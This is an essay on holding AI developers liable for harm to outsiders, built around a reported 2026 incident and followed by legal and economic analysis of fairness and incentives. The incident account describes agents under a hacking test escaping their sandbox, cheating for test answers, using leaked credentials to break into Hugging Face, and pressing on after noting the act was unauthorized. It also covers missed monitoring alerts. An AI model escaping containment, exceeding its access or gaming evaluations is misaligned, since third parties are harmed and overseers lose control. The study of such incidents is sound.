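# Making those who profit from AI systems answer for their risks

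## Who gains from an AI system and who bears its losses

Lawyers and philosophers have long disputed who should pay when an activity that enriches one person injures another who had no say in it. With AI, the companies that build and run the systems, and the investors who finance them, collect most of the income, while people outside the business can bear the loss from a failure. Economists call such a loss an externality, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. Proposals to change this are all based on the principle that whoever profits from an AI system, and decides how to build and use it, should also pay for the harm it does to others.

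### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a program that carries out a long task in many steps with little human supervision. Nobody at OpenAI had told these agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of problems in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it had run the test without the filters that stop its public products from doing such dangerous work, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum ability.

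The test ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct connection to the internet. One program that served the sandbox had internet access so that it could fetch software packages, and the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in it. They then searched other companies' systems for the test's answers, using login credentials that people had left exposed online and further flaws in Hugging Face's own software. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), traces much of this to problems that the models could not solve. No OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised during the incident. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they kept going because they had read online that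 the grading program also checked how a model reached its answer. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) dated the intrusion at Hugging Face to July 11–13, citing the company's co-founder. Its unnamed sources said that OpenAI recognised its own agent only after Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and that Hugging Face called the FBI before it heard from OpenAI. An OpenAI spokeswoman alleged "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were. OpenAI's August account supports the main dates. A security alert on July 19 set off the investigation, and staff made the link to Hugging Face on July 20, nine days after the intrusion began. The company went public the next day.

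If the earlier signs are included, the count rises to almost eight weeks. OpenAI says that an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant, and the tests resumed after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had also raised an alert on June 27, and that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that outside researchers later found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts as early as May.

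Hugging Face bore most of the damage outside OpenAI. The agents reached some of its internal datasets and several of its credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and advised its users to change their access tokens. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI also reported that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, and an executive at Modal Labs, a cloud company, confirmed that they had hacked one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI's own work was disrupted, since it locked away the research model and delayed some training, but its customers noticed nothing. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, judged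 the immediate consequences limited but said the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

### The chain of actors

OpenAI and Hugging Face represent two of the several kinds of organisation, each with its own stake, that stand between the people who fund an AI system and the people it may hurt.

| Actor | What it gains | What it controls | What it stands to lose |
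|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | A rising share price, perhaps dividends | Funding, and often votes on who runs the company | The money they put in |
| Suppliers of computing power and data | Payment for chips, cloud services and datasets | Whom they supply, and on what terms | Future sales |
| Developer, which trains the model or controls its design | Fees for access to the model, and the value of the company itself | Training, testing, built-in safeguards, the decision to release | Customers, reputation, and damages up to the value of its assets |
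| Firm that adapts the model | A specialised product without the cost of training a model from scratch | Further training, added tools, changes to the safeguards | Its business, often a small one |
| Deployer, which puts the system to use in its own service or operations | Cheaper or better work | The system's tasks, its access to other systems, human supervision | Customers, reputation, damages |
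| User | Help with a task | The instructions, and whether to rely on the result | Money, data or health, if the result is bad |
| Third party, who neither made the system, sold it nor agreed to use it | At most a share in benefits to the public at large | Only its own precautions | Whatever the system damages |

These roles depend on the system involved and are not fixed for each company. OpenAI was both developer and deployer because it was running its own models in its own operations. Hugging Face makes its money in the AI industry, yet it was as much a third party to OpenAI's test models as a hospital would have been. It was also a deployer during the same episode. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone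 can download and run on their own machines. As the deployer, Hugging Face would have had to answer for it if GLM-5.2 had destroyed a customer's data.

Most adjacent parties in the chain from investor to user have a contract with each other. A deployer that worries about a model can ask for a lower price or for an indemnity, a promise by the other party to cover its losses or legal costs. Users have less room to bargain because they usually accept the company's standard terms, but they can decline the service. A third party has no contract and no chance to refuse. Hugging Face could not have charged OpenAI for the risk of the July test because it did not know the test was taking place.

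Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose no more than they invested. If an investor puts $10 million into a developer and the company grows tenfold, the stake is worth $100 million. If the company's system instead causes damage far beyond everything the company owns, the investor loses $10 million and the victims bear whatever losses the company cannot pay for. OpenAI may seek investment on this scale. Reuters reported that its executives were preparing a possible sale of shares to the public to help finance the billions its growth would require.

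Third parties benefit from AI, and even from tests like this one. OpenAI runs them to learn which safeguards a model needs before release, and this helps everyone who might otherwise encounter an unsafe model. But Hugging Face benefited no more than anyone else and bore a far larger share of the losses.

How far the supplier should share the loss is harder to judge. OpenAI was running Artifactory, a package manager made by the software company JFrog, on its own machines, and the agents got out through a flaw in it. JFrog had earned money from the flawed product but had no say in what OpenAI ran behind it. How to treat such a supplier is part of the wider problem of dividing responsibility among several actors.

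### Liability, blame and giving an account

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. The victim always bears the loss first, and keeps bearing it unless they can find a legal rule that shifts it to someone else. Three kinds of rule matter most for AI.

Negligence makes a person or company liable only for failing to take reasonable care. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it such care, fell short of what a sensible company would have done, and so caused the loss. The observations in May and the alert of June 27 would support Hugging Face's case. OpenAI could reply that it had isolated the test and that the agents escaped through a flaw nobody had known about. It could also point to the weaknesses in Hugging Face's own software, for which many courts would reduce an award. Much of the damage also consists of staff time and consultants' fees, and courts in many countries are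 reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Courts have traditionally applied this rule to only a short list of activities, such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. If a court added the testing of hacking agents to the list, the June alert would no longer matter, and Hugging Face would need to prove only that the agents had caused its loss.

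Product liability holds the makers and sellers of a defective product responsible for the harm it causes, in many legal systems without proof of carelessness. It works well for ordinary goods, such as a kettle that explodes, and it can protect bystanders as well as buyers. It fits the July incident badly because the model behind most of the intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

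Laws against hacking are a possible alternative, but legislators wrote them with human intruders in mind. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the British statute dates from 1990 and may be harder to apply if OpenAI's failing was negligence or recklessness in designing, containing or deploying the system.

So under the ordinary rules Hugging Face pays, unless it persuades OpenAI or a court otherwise. Its chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and the complete records of what the agents had done, rather than suing, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported on July 27 that OpenAI had agreed to neither request. A well-known company can at least make such a demand in public, but the users who had to change their access tokens are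 in a weaker position. If, for illustration, a hundred thousand of them spent fifteen minutes each on it, they lost 25,000 hours in total, more than twelve years of full-time work, but none of them lost enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

Moral responsibility, meaning who deserves blame, is separate from liability. A firm under strict liability may owe money although it did nothing wrong, while an engineer who ignored a warning may deserve blame but owe nothing. The agents complicate the question of blame. One of them produced the reasoning "This is arguably unauthorized" and then joined the attack anyway. The technology newsletter Platformer warns that attributing intent to models risks absolving the people who built them, and argues that a company can be responsible for a model's behaviour even when it does not fully control the model. Liability is simpler, because an agent owns nothing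 that a court could take. Since January 2026, a company in California also cannot plead in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. A legal nonprofit relies on this rule in a lawsuit over the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

Accountability, in the narrow sense, is a duty to explain oneself. Members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for answers about the breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*, but even a full reply would not cover the cost of rebuilding servers. Hugging Face has demanded both an explanation, in the form of records, and compensation, in the form of computing power. OpenAI has partly met the demand for an explanation, with a long technical report of its own and a separate investigation by two outside research groups,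 METR and Redwood Research.

It is unsettled whether existing law can compensate people harmed by AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found it uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different kinds of task. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, has warned that liability for autonomous agents remains an open legal question. The July incident shows that, whatever the legal rule, a victim might never learn whom to sue unless the company whose model attacked it discloses its role. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it did not know which model had carried it out or whose model it was. It found out because OpenAI discovered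 the traces in its own systems and came forward.

### Two arguments for one thesis

People who want AI companies to carry more of the risk give two reasons. The first is that it is unfair for a company to keep the gains from a risky activity while the losses fall on people who had no share in the gains and no say in the risk. The second is that having to pay for the harm it causes gives a company an incentive to prevent it. If outsiders bear the losses instead, the company will spend too little on safety, even if nobody there means any harm.

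The two arguments often support the same policy. If OpenAI paid Hugging Face's costs, the loss would move to the party that stood to profit, and OpenAI would have a stronger motive to act on the next alert. Other policies satisfy only one of the arguments. A flat levy on every developer to compensate victims would put the losses on those who profit, but a careless developer would pay no more than a careful one. A fine paid to the state would give the careless developer a reason to be more careful, but Hugging Face would still have to cover its own costs.

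## The argument from fairness: whoever takes the gains should carry the risks

The fairness argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An actor, such as an AI company, imposes a risk on other people.
2. It does so for its own gain.
3. The people at risk neither consented nor share the gain in proportion.
4. So the actor, and not they, should bear the loss if harm follows.

Carelessness appears nowhere in these steps. If the argument is sound, it applies to careful companies as well as careless ones.

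### Testing the premises

The July incident seems to satisfy the first premise, since OpenAI ran the test and exposed outsiders to it. But the agents also relied on flaws in Hugging Face's software. Abbas acknowledges in *Businesses, Technological Innovations, and Responsibility* that scholars such as the economist Ronald Coase would see both sides as jointly causing every harm. A defender can reply that imposing a risk means more than contributing to an accident. OpenAI decided to run hacking agents, and Hugging Face made no decision about the test.

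The second premise is too narrow if it requires gain to be the motive, because a company could then avoid responsibility by pointing to its good intentions. OpenAI, for example, ran the test partly to make its models safer. A company should meet the premise if it stood to gain, whatever its motive. To be responsible, it must also have created the risk. The forensic specialists Hugging Face brought in presumably earned money because of the break-in, and nobody thinks they should pay for it.

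The third premise is the most disputable, because many of the people at risk also benefit. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year from a system that gives each of 10 million outsiders a benefit worth $5 and a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $200,000. The average loss is $2 per person, so beforehand the system looks like a good deal for every outsider. By the end of the year, about 100 of them have each gained $5 and lost $200,000. Whether the third premise is true of this system depends on whether fairness depends on people's prospects or on what happens to them.

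Even if all three premises hold, the argument still needs a reason why the people who profit should cover the loss, rather than taxpayers or the victims' own insurers. The conclusion also makes them liable for the full loss, even when it exceeds their gain. A developer that earned $1 million from a system that did $10 million of damage would owe $10 million, although paying $1 million would already remove its profit.

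### Where the idea comes from

Lawyers often cite a Latin maxim for this idea, *cuius commoda eius et incommoda*, which means that whoever has the advantages of a thing also has its disadvantages. Cusmà Piccione (2020) points out in *Della regula 'cuius commoda eius incommoda' o (rectius) del suo contrarium* that the Roman text behind the maxim states the reverse. The jurist Paul wrote that the advantages of a thing naturally go to the person who will bear its disadvantages. Another Roman passage applies the same idea to someone who takes draught animals on trial and hires them out before buying them. He has to hand over the hire money, because nobody should profit from a thing before carrying its risk. Byzantine lawyers reversed Paul's sentence when they translated it into Greek, and modern courts use the reversed form. In May 2020 Italy's highest court relied on it to make school authorities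 answer for harm done by outsiders they use in their work.

So Roman law gives the modern maxim little support. Under the modern version, an AI company that takes the profits has to cover the losses, whereas Paul's version would give outsiders who carry the risk a claim to some of the profits.

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, defended compensation for bystanders without mentioning gain. In his account, victims have a right to recover when the risk that harmed them was greater in degree than the risks they imposed in return, and different in kind. He called such risks non-reciprocal. A pilot endangers the people living under the flight path, who do nothing comparable to the pilot, so they can recover if the plane crashes on them. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, and neither owes the other anything for a collision unless one of them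 flew carelessly. The principle is that everyone has a right to roughly the same security from risk, however socially useful the risky activity is. One of Fletcher's main examples is a 1910 Minnesota case in which a captain sensibly kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a storm, and the ship's owner still had to pay $500 for the damage.

This test gives Hugging Face a good claim, since it was not running hacking agents that might have escaped into OpenAI's servers. But the claim could weaken over time if most companies come to run agents that occasionally damage one another's systems. Those companies would then impose similar risks on one another, as drivers do, and Fletcher's reason for compensating them without proof of carelessness would no longer apply. People who run no agents would keep their claim.

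In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2014) found no convincing moral basis for Fletcher's test. He argued that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and how the activity's benefits are distributed. The benefits might matter in the case of an air ambulance, for example, which endangers villagers who pose no danger to it but also rescues them.

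The legal scholar Gregory Keating defends a version of the argument called enterprise liability, in which gain is central. Keating (2001), in *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability*, reduces it to two propositions. An activity should bear the costs of the accidents characteristic of it, and those costs should be shared among the people who profit from the activity, rather than falling on the victim alone or on people in unrelated activities. The four-step argument needs this assumption to reach its conclusion. Keating traces the theory to the workers' compensation laws that Britain and the United States passed around 1900, which made employers pay for injuries at work whether or not they were at fault.

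*The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (Keating, 1997) looks most closely at a case about a drunken sailor. One night in 1963, a seaman returning to his Coast Guard ship, which was in a floating drydock in Brooklyn, turned some wheels on the drydock wall, flooding the dock's tanks and partly sinking both dock and ship. Judge Henry Friendly held that the government, as his employer, had to pay, because a business cannot justly disclaim accidents characteristic of its activities, and drunken sailors are characteristic of running ships. If the man had instead burned down the bar where he had been drinking, the government would have owed nothing. Friendly doubted that making the government pay would prevent accidents, since the dock's owner could more easily have put locks on the valves, and he rejected the idea that the government should pay merely because it could afford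 to.

Keating concludes that it can be reasonable for an enterprise to run a risk and still unreasonable for it to refuse to pay for the resulting harm, if it can spread the cost over the people who benefit. Judges seem to find this argument attractive. Keating cites James Henderson's study of American product liability decisions, which found that judges who gave policy reasons developed fairness arguments 18% more often than efficiency arguments, but had more trouble explaining the fairness arguments.

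The trader and essayist Nassim Taleb and the philosopher Constantine Sandis argue in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) that anyone involved in an action that might harm others should be exposed to some damage from it. They consider this rule necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Their favourite precedent is the Babylonian code of Hammurabi, which prescribed death for a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner. They accept a financial penalty as a substitute.

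A short calculation shows what worries them. Suppose a manager receives a fraction γ of the gains in every good period, pays nothing in a bad one, and loses the job after the first bad one. If F is the probability of a good period and G the average gain in it, the manager's expected pay is roughly

γ × G × F / (1 − F).

If nine years in ten are good, the last factor is 0.9/0.1, so the manager collects an average of nine annual bonuses before the first loss. The formula doesn't include the size of that loss, so the manager earns the same whether the bad year costs others $1 million or $1 billion.

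However, Taleb and Sandis's rule supports only part of the conclusion in step 4, because it makes the actor share in the loss without requiring anyone to compensate the victims. An AI executive who loses a fortune and a reputation after an accident has had skin in the game, even if the victims receive nothing.

The best-known statement about AI developers' responsibility is weaker still. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers have signed the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles from a conference the non-profit organised. Under the ninth, designers and builders of advanced AI are "stakeholders in the moral implications" of what it does and of how others use or misuse it, and they have the chance and the duty to affect the outcome. This principle bases responsibility on developers' power to influence what happens, and it doesn't mention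 profit or payment. Two other principles call for sharing AI's benefits and prosperity widely, which is closer to Paul's version of the maxim than to the modern one.

### Fault, causation and control

The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Keating quotes, defined the benefit principle as the idea that "accidental losses should be borne according to the degree to which people benefit". The principle has support across political lines. The libertarian Robert Nozick, for example, thought it fairest to charge the cost of airport noise to airports, airlines and ultimately passengers.

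Three rival principles would assign the loss on other grounds.

- **Fault.** The loss goes to whoever failed to take reasonable care. Abbas cites a judge whom Oliver Wendell Holmes quoted with approval, and for whom an unavoidable accident was simply the victim's misfortune.
- **Causation.** The loss goes to whoever's activity caused it. Richard Epstein, who defends this view, partly relies on benefit too. He objects that a careful defendant who escapes liability keeps the benefits of an action while a stranger bears its costs.
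- **Control.** The loss goes to whoever could have prevented it. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, proposes a standard of this kind for AI, holding people and institutions to account according to their "knowledge, authority, and ability to intervene".

In ordinary cases all four point to the same company. They come apart in the following ones.

| Case | Benefit | Fault | Causation | Control |
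|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pension saver holds an AI company's shares through an index fund | The saver pays a tiny share | The saver pays nothing | The saver pays nothing | The saver pays nothing |
| A non-profit releases a model free of charge | Mainly the users pay | The non-profit pays if it was careless | The non-profit pays, perhaps along with the user | The non-profit pays for what it could have prevented before release |
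| A user gains more than the developer | The user pays the larger part | Whoever was careless pays | Both may pay | The user pays for bad instructions, the developer for weak safeguards |
| A careful developer's model still causes harm | The developer and its customers pay | The victim bears the loss | The developer pays | The developer pays if the decision to release counts as control |

The small amounts involved weaken the objection that the benefit principle would make pension savers pay when they may not even know that their fund holds the shares. If a saver's stake is worth $500 and the company is worth $500 billion, the saver owns a billionth of it. When the company pays $1 billion in damages, the saver's part is $1. The saver doesn't have to be billed, because the payment lowers the value of the shares. It is harder to decide whether savers should ever lose more than their stake,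 which the law on limited liability currently rules out.

A model that a non-profit releases for free is a more serious difficulty. If "benefit" means profit, the non-profit owes nothing, and someone injured by its model has a worse claim than someone injured in the same way by a commercial one. If "benefit" includes reputation, donations and progress towards the organisation's goals, the non-profit owes something, but nobody can say how much. The users benefit most, but they pay nothing for the model, so their share can't be collected through its price. Liability based on causation handles this case better, because the victim's claim does not depend on whether the model was sold or given away. Anyone who holds the benefit principle therefore needs either a second principle for activities that make no money or a public fund.

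A user can gain more from an AI system than its developer does. A subscriber might pay $20 a month for an agent that earns them $50,000 and damages a stranger's business in the process, while the developer makes only a few dollars from that subscriber. Keating counts buyers among those who profit, but he would spread the cost over all of them rather than charging one buyer for all of it. If the agent does $60 million of damage a year and has 10 million subscribers, the developer can pay the victims first and then recover the money by raising the price by 50 cents a month. This matches cost to benefit only roughly, because a subscriber who gained nothing pays the same 50 cents, and charging by use would match it more closely. If the subscriber told the agent to do the damage, the subscriber should pay for it alone, because fault is then a better guide than benefit to who should pay.

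The principles disagree most when a careful developer's system causes harm. Under the fault principle, the victim bears the loss because the developer did everything one could reasonably ask. Abbas replies that a business choosing an innovative product knows that precautions will not prevent every accident, especially at a large scale, and goes ahead for the profit. Taleb and Sandis make a similar point: if an action ends in tragedy once in a thousand times, someone who performs it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of causing at least one tragedy and can hardly call it bad luck. Popular AI models handle far more than 3,000 requests. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, adds that following the best current practice may not be enough for AI, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced systems reliably safe.

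Abbas limits the argument to foreseeable harms, but it is unclear how precisely a developer has to foresee them. Fletcher would excuse unavoidable ignorance. He cites a Utah company whose blasting frightened the mink on a nearby farm into killing 230 of their young. The company did not have to pay because nobody could have expected this. Friendly was stricter in the drydock case, where it was enough that sailors might do some kind of damage. By that standard, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that the agents had escaped through an unknown flaw. It was testing their ability to find and exploit flaws, so a break-in was an accident characteristic of the work, even if nobody could have predicted the route.

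### Objections

In an interview with Politico in October 2026, Sam Altman gave a popular reason for the public to accept some of the risk. Asked how OpenAI's views on regulation differed from Anthropic's, he said "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and the agency it gives people. *Sam Altman says the world must accept AI's 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expected people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI. He thought preventing every hack and scam would mean restricting access too severely. He would accept "bounded risks" but not catastrophic ones.

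Even if Altman is right about all of this, he hasn't shown that victims should go uncompensated. He was discussing which risks to allow, and the fairness argument is about who pays for them. The greater a system's benefits, the easier it is to pay the victims out of them. In the example of the 10 million outsiders, the hundred victims lose $20 million in total. The developer could cover that with 2% of its earnings. If the outsiders shared it equally instead, each would pay $2 and keep a benefit of $3. Either arrangement preserves the system and its benefits without ruining anyone.

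The objection is stronger as an argument that the public should contribute to the compensation. Keating cites a California ruling that the community should bear the costs of police abuse because it benefits substantially from lawful policing. The same reasoning would support paying some of AI's victims out of taxes. Abbas would rather let companies raise their prices, arguing that people will pay more for a product that is worth more to them than it costs. Higher prices would make customers contribute, but not people who benefit without buying the product, such as patients who later receive a drug that researchers found with AI. A company that has to cover every loss but can charge for only some of the benefits may abandon a project that is good for society overall. For such projects, it is fair for the public to pay part of the compensation, provided the victims themselves do not have to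 supply it.

Critics also object that benefiting from an AI system without controlling it is no reason to be blamed for the harm it causes. They are right, but people can have a duty to pay without being to blame. Such a duty is easier to accept for a company that chose to run the risk than for a pension saver who made no such choice.

Abbas's example of a drilling company suggests an answer for the saver. Drilling in one area would cause small earthquakes despite all precautions. If the company owns the surrounding land, it expects a return of 8% with a standard deviation of 6%. If neighbours own the land and cannot claim for the damage, it expects 10% with a standard deviation of 4%. With a safe return of 2%, the gain per unit of risk rises from (8 − 2)/6 = 1 to (10 − 2)/4 = 2 when neighbours own the land. The drilling and the earthquakes are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes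 entirely from the neighbours bearing the damage. A saver who holds shares in the company and loses the extra two percentage points is no more to blame than before, and only stops receiving money that the neighbours had been supplying.

The objection that compensation does not make it permissible to impose a risk of death is much harder to answer. Setting aside $10 million for someone's family does not entitle a company to kill that person for profit. Papayannis (2025), in *Tort Law without Interpersonal Justice*, criticises Keating on related grounds, arguing that in Keating's account of strict liability people have no duty to avoid harming others, only a duty to pay afterwards. This might be tolerable for the costs of the July incident, since money would replace most of what Hugging Face lost, but a person who has been killed cannot receive the money.

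Defenders of the benefit principle should concede the point. Fletcher describes compensation as a surrogate for the equal security to which everyone has a right, and that surrogate may be a poor one. Societies allow some activities that kill bystanders, such as flying and driving, because the activities are useful and the risk to each person is small, and they usually subject them to public rules. Compensation adds to these reasons but cannot replace them. Taleb and Sandis, who insist that decision-makers be exposed to harm, still hold that the acceptable probability of a disaster falls as its possible size grows, and that certain people should never take certain decisions when whole systems are at risk. In the extreme case of human extinction, as Weil observes, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit.

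## The argument from incentives, and what other industries show

The argument from incentives is about how a company decides what to spend on safety. Let x be its yearly spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and L the loss if the accident happens. The total cost of the risk, to the company and everyone else together, is

x + p(x)L.

Spending more on safety makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar usually helps less than the one before. The best level of spending minimizes the combined cost of precautions and accidents. Some accidents will still happen at that level, because preventing them would cost more than the harm they do. A company that never has to pay for the harm bears only the cost of precautions, so it minimizes its costs by spending nothing on them.

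### A $20 million safeguard

Suppose a developer's system has a 4% chance each year of doing $2 billion of damage to third parties, and a safeguard costing $20 million a year would cut the chance to 1%. The safeguard would reduce the expected harm (the loss multiplied by its probability) from $80 million a year to $20 million. That is $60 million less expected harm for $20 million, but whether the developer buys the safeguard depends on the liability rule.

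| Rule | Developer's expected cost without the safeguard | Developer's expected cost with it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $20 million | Does without |
| Negligence, if courts treat the safeguard as part of reasonable care | $80 million | $20 million | Buys it |
| Strict liability | $80 million | $40 million | Buys it |

Under negligence, a developer that has bought the safeguard owes nothing if an accident happens anyway, so third parties bear the remaining $20 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer bears it. The developer buys the safeguard under either rule, and neither makes it overspend. If a second safeguard cost $30 million and cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%, it would prevent only $10 million of expected harm. The developer would refuse it under strict liability, and also under negligence if courts set the standard of care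 correctly.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics, credits a 1973 paper by John Prather Brown with proving that strict liability and negligence both produce the right level of care. The survey adds that a court needs much less information under strict liability, because it only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, it also has to work out the best level of care and find out how much care the defendant took. The negligence standard therefore leaves out any precaution the court cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. For an AI developer, that might be how closely the staff on call read their monitoring alerts. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to make sure they read the alerts closely, even if nobody could prove that they had not.

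The table assumes that the developer expects to pay for all the harm it causes. It may expect to pay less, because some victims never learn whose system hurt them, some lose too little to sue, and a large enough loss would exceed the developer's assets. If it expects to pay for a fraction s of the harm, the safeguard saves it s × $60 million, so it buys the safeguard only if s is more than a third. It would therefore still buy the safeguard if it expected to pay for only half the harm. If a safeguard that prevented the same harm cost $50 million, the developer would buy it only if s were more than five sixths.

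Apart from the law, companies also have reason to be careful because an accident can drive customers away. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) examines how strong this pressure is, using the example of food poisoning at restaurants. If diners know the risk at each restaurant, a careless one loses business and the law adds little incentive. If they know only the average risk, a careful restaurant cannot charge more for its clean kitchen, because diners cannot tell it from the others, and so all restaurants take too little care. Most buyers of AI systems are probably closer to the diners who know only the average risk. Third parties are in a worse position than either group of diners, because they are not customers and cannot respond by buying elsewhere.

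### How much AI, and how soon

Shavell's main result in 1980 was that negligence leads people to do too much of a risky activity, even if everyone takes proper care. A careful driver will still hit a pedestrian once in a while. Under negligence, the driver owes nothing for such an accident and so has no reason to consider it when deciding whether to make a trip. Under strict liability, drivers pay for these accidents too, so they make a trip only if it is worth more to them than the harm it is expected to cause.

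Let z be the number of times someone engages in an activity, such as driving, and b(z) the benefit. Society does best when b(z) − z(x + p(x)L) is as large as possible. This happens when the driver continues until the benefit of one more trip has fallen to x + p(x)L, the cost of taking care plus the expected harm that remains despite it. Under a negligence rule, a careful driver bears only x per trip, and so continues until the benefit has fallen to x. The driver therefore makes too many trips, and the excess grows with the remaining expected harm, p(x)L.

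For an AI developer, the activity might be putting a system to new uses. Suppose the developer in the example is considering four new uses. Each needs its own $20 million safeguard and leaves third parties with $20 million of expected harm a year.

| Use | Income before these costs | Profit under negligence | Profit under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | $100 million | $80 million | $60 million |
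| Customer service | $60 million | $40 million | $20 million |
| Medical diagnosis | $35 million | $15 million | −$5 million |
| Controlling factory machinery | $15 million | −$5 million | −$25 million |

The developer enters three markets under negligence but only two under strict liability, which keeps it out of diagnosis. Under negligence, diagnosis earns the developer $15 million a year, while third parties lose an average of $20 million a year. If the developer's income equals the full benefit of the diagnoses, they leave society $5 million a year worse off.

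Competition makes the same correction through prices. In Shavell's example, taxi companies under strict liability raise their fares by the expected cost of injuries to pedestrians, so people take fewer taxis. An AI agent would likewise cost more if its price included the damage it does to strangers, and people would stop using it for jobs that are barely worth doing.

The reasoning also applies to when a developer releases a system. Suppose three more months of testing would cost a developer $50 million in income and prevent $60 million of expected harm. Under strict liability it waits, because waiting saves it $10 million. Under negligence it waits only if it expects a court to consider the earlier release careless. Strict liability would therefore slow the release of systems whose risks are large compared with a few months' income, and hardly affect the others.

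It is disputed whether courts deciding negligence cases would really ignore a company's decision to release an AI system. Weil, who favours strict liability, expects them to be reluctant to ask whether the company should have trained and deployed a poorly understood system at all, and compares this to driving an SUV. If Weil runs someone over, a court will ask about speeding, texting and drinking, but not whether Weil needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to others.

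The legal scholar Ramakrishnan disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that releasing a model despite a substantial risk that it will behave dangerously can count as a lack of care. Courts have made similar judgments before. A Pennsylvania court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case, a judge wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan accepts that no court would question a driver's choice of a longer, prettier route, and attributes this to social norms that tolerate such driving but not the release of dangerous AI.

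Ramakrishnan is probably right about a single reckless release, which a jury can understand and condemn. Gradual growth is harder to judge. A court could hardly decide that a careful developer should have served 10 million users instead of 12 million, or entered a new market a year later, and Shavell's result concerns those decisions. They may matter more for AI than for older technologies. A negligence rule leaves victims with all the losses from accidents that happen even though everyone involved behaved properly, and Li, Faure and Havu (2022) suggest in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* that such accidents may be more common with AI because the systems are so opaque.

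Strict liability has a weakness when victims can also affect the risk. A victim such as Hugging Face would still have a reason to repair flaws in its software, since courts can reduce a careless victim's award. But a victim who takes reasonable care and expects full compensation has no reason to limit how often it is exposed. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the harm and both sides' care can make both choose the right amount of activity, since each would have to bear the whole loss. Strict liability is better when the injurer's activity matters more than the victim's. This is probably true of AI for most third parties, because they can do little to avoid other people's systems.

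According to the 2005 survey, both sides would have the right incentives if the injurer paid the state for the harm and the victims bore their own losses, but this would be as unfair to the victims as any other fine that leaves them uncompensated.

### Benefits that nobody pays for

The strongest objection to making developers pay for all the harm they cause is that they receive only part of the benefit they create. Suppose the diagnoses in the example also bring $10 million a year in benefits to people who pay nothing for them, perhaps because earlier treatment stops infections from spreading. The diagnoses are then worth $45 million a year and cost $40 million, including the harm, so society gains $5 million from them. The developer still loses $5 million under strict liability, so it stops offering them, though it would have continued under negligence.

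Ramakrishnan considers this objection powerful for any AI system and especially for general-purpose models, which are likely to help many people who never pay the developer. It also applies to much smaller decisions than whether to enter a market, such as how freely a model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. A developer that has to pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves has a reason to make the model refuse far more often than is good for users as a whole. This reason largely disappears if the developer has to pay only when giving the answer was unjustified. Ramakrishnan adds that liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market, although vaccines are among the most useful products.

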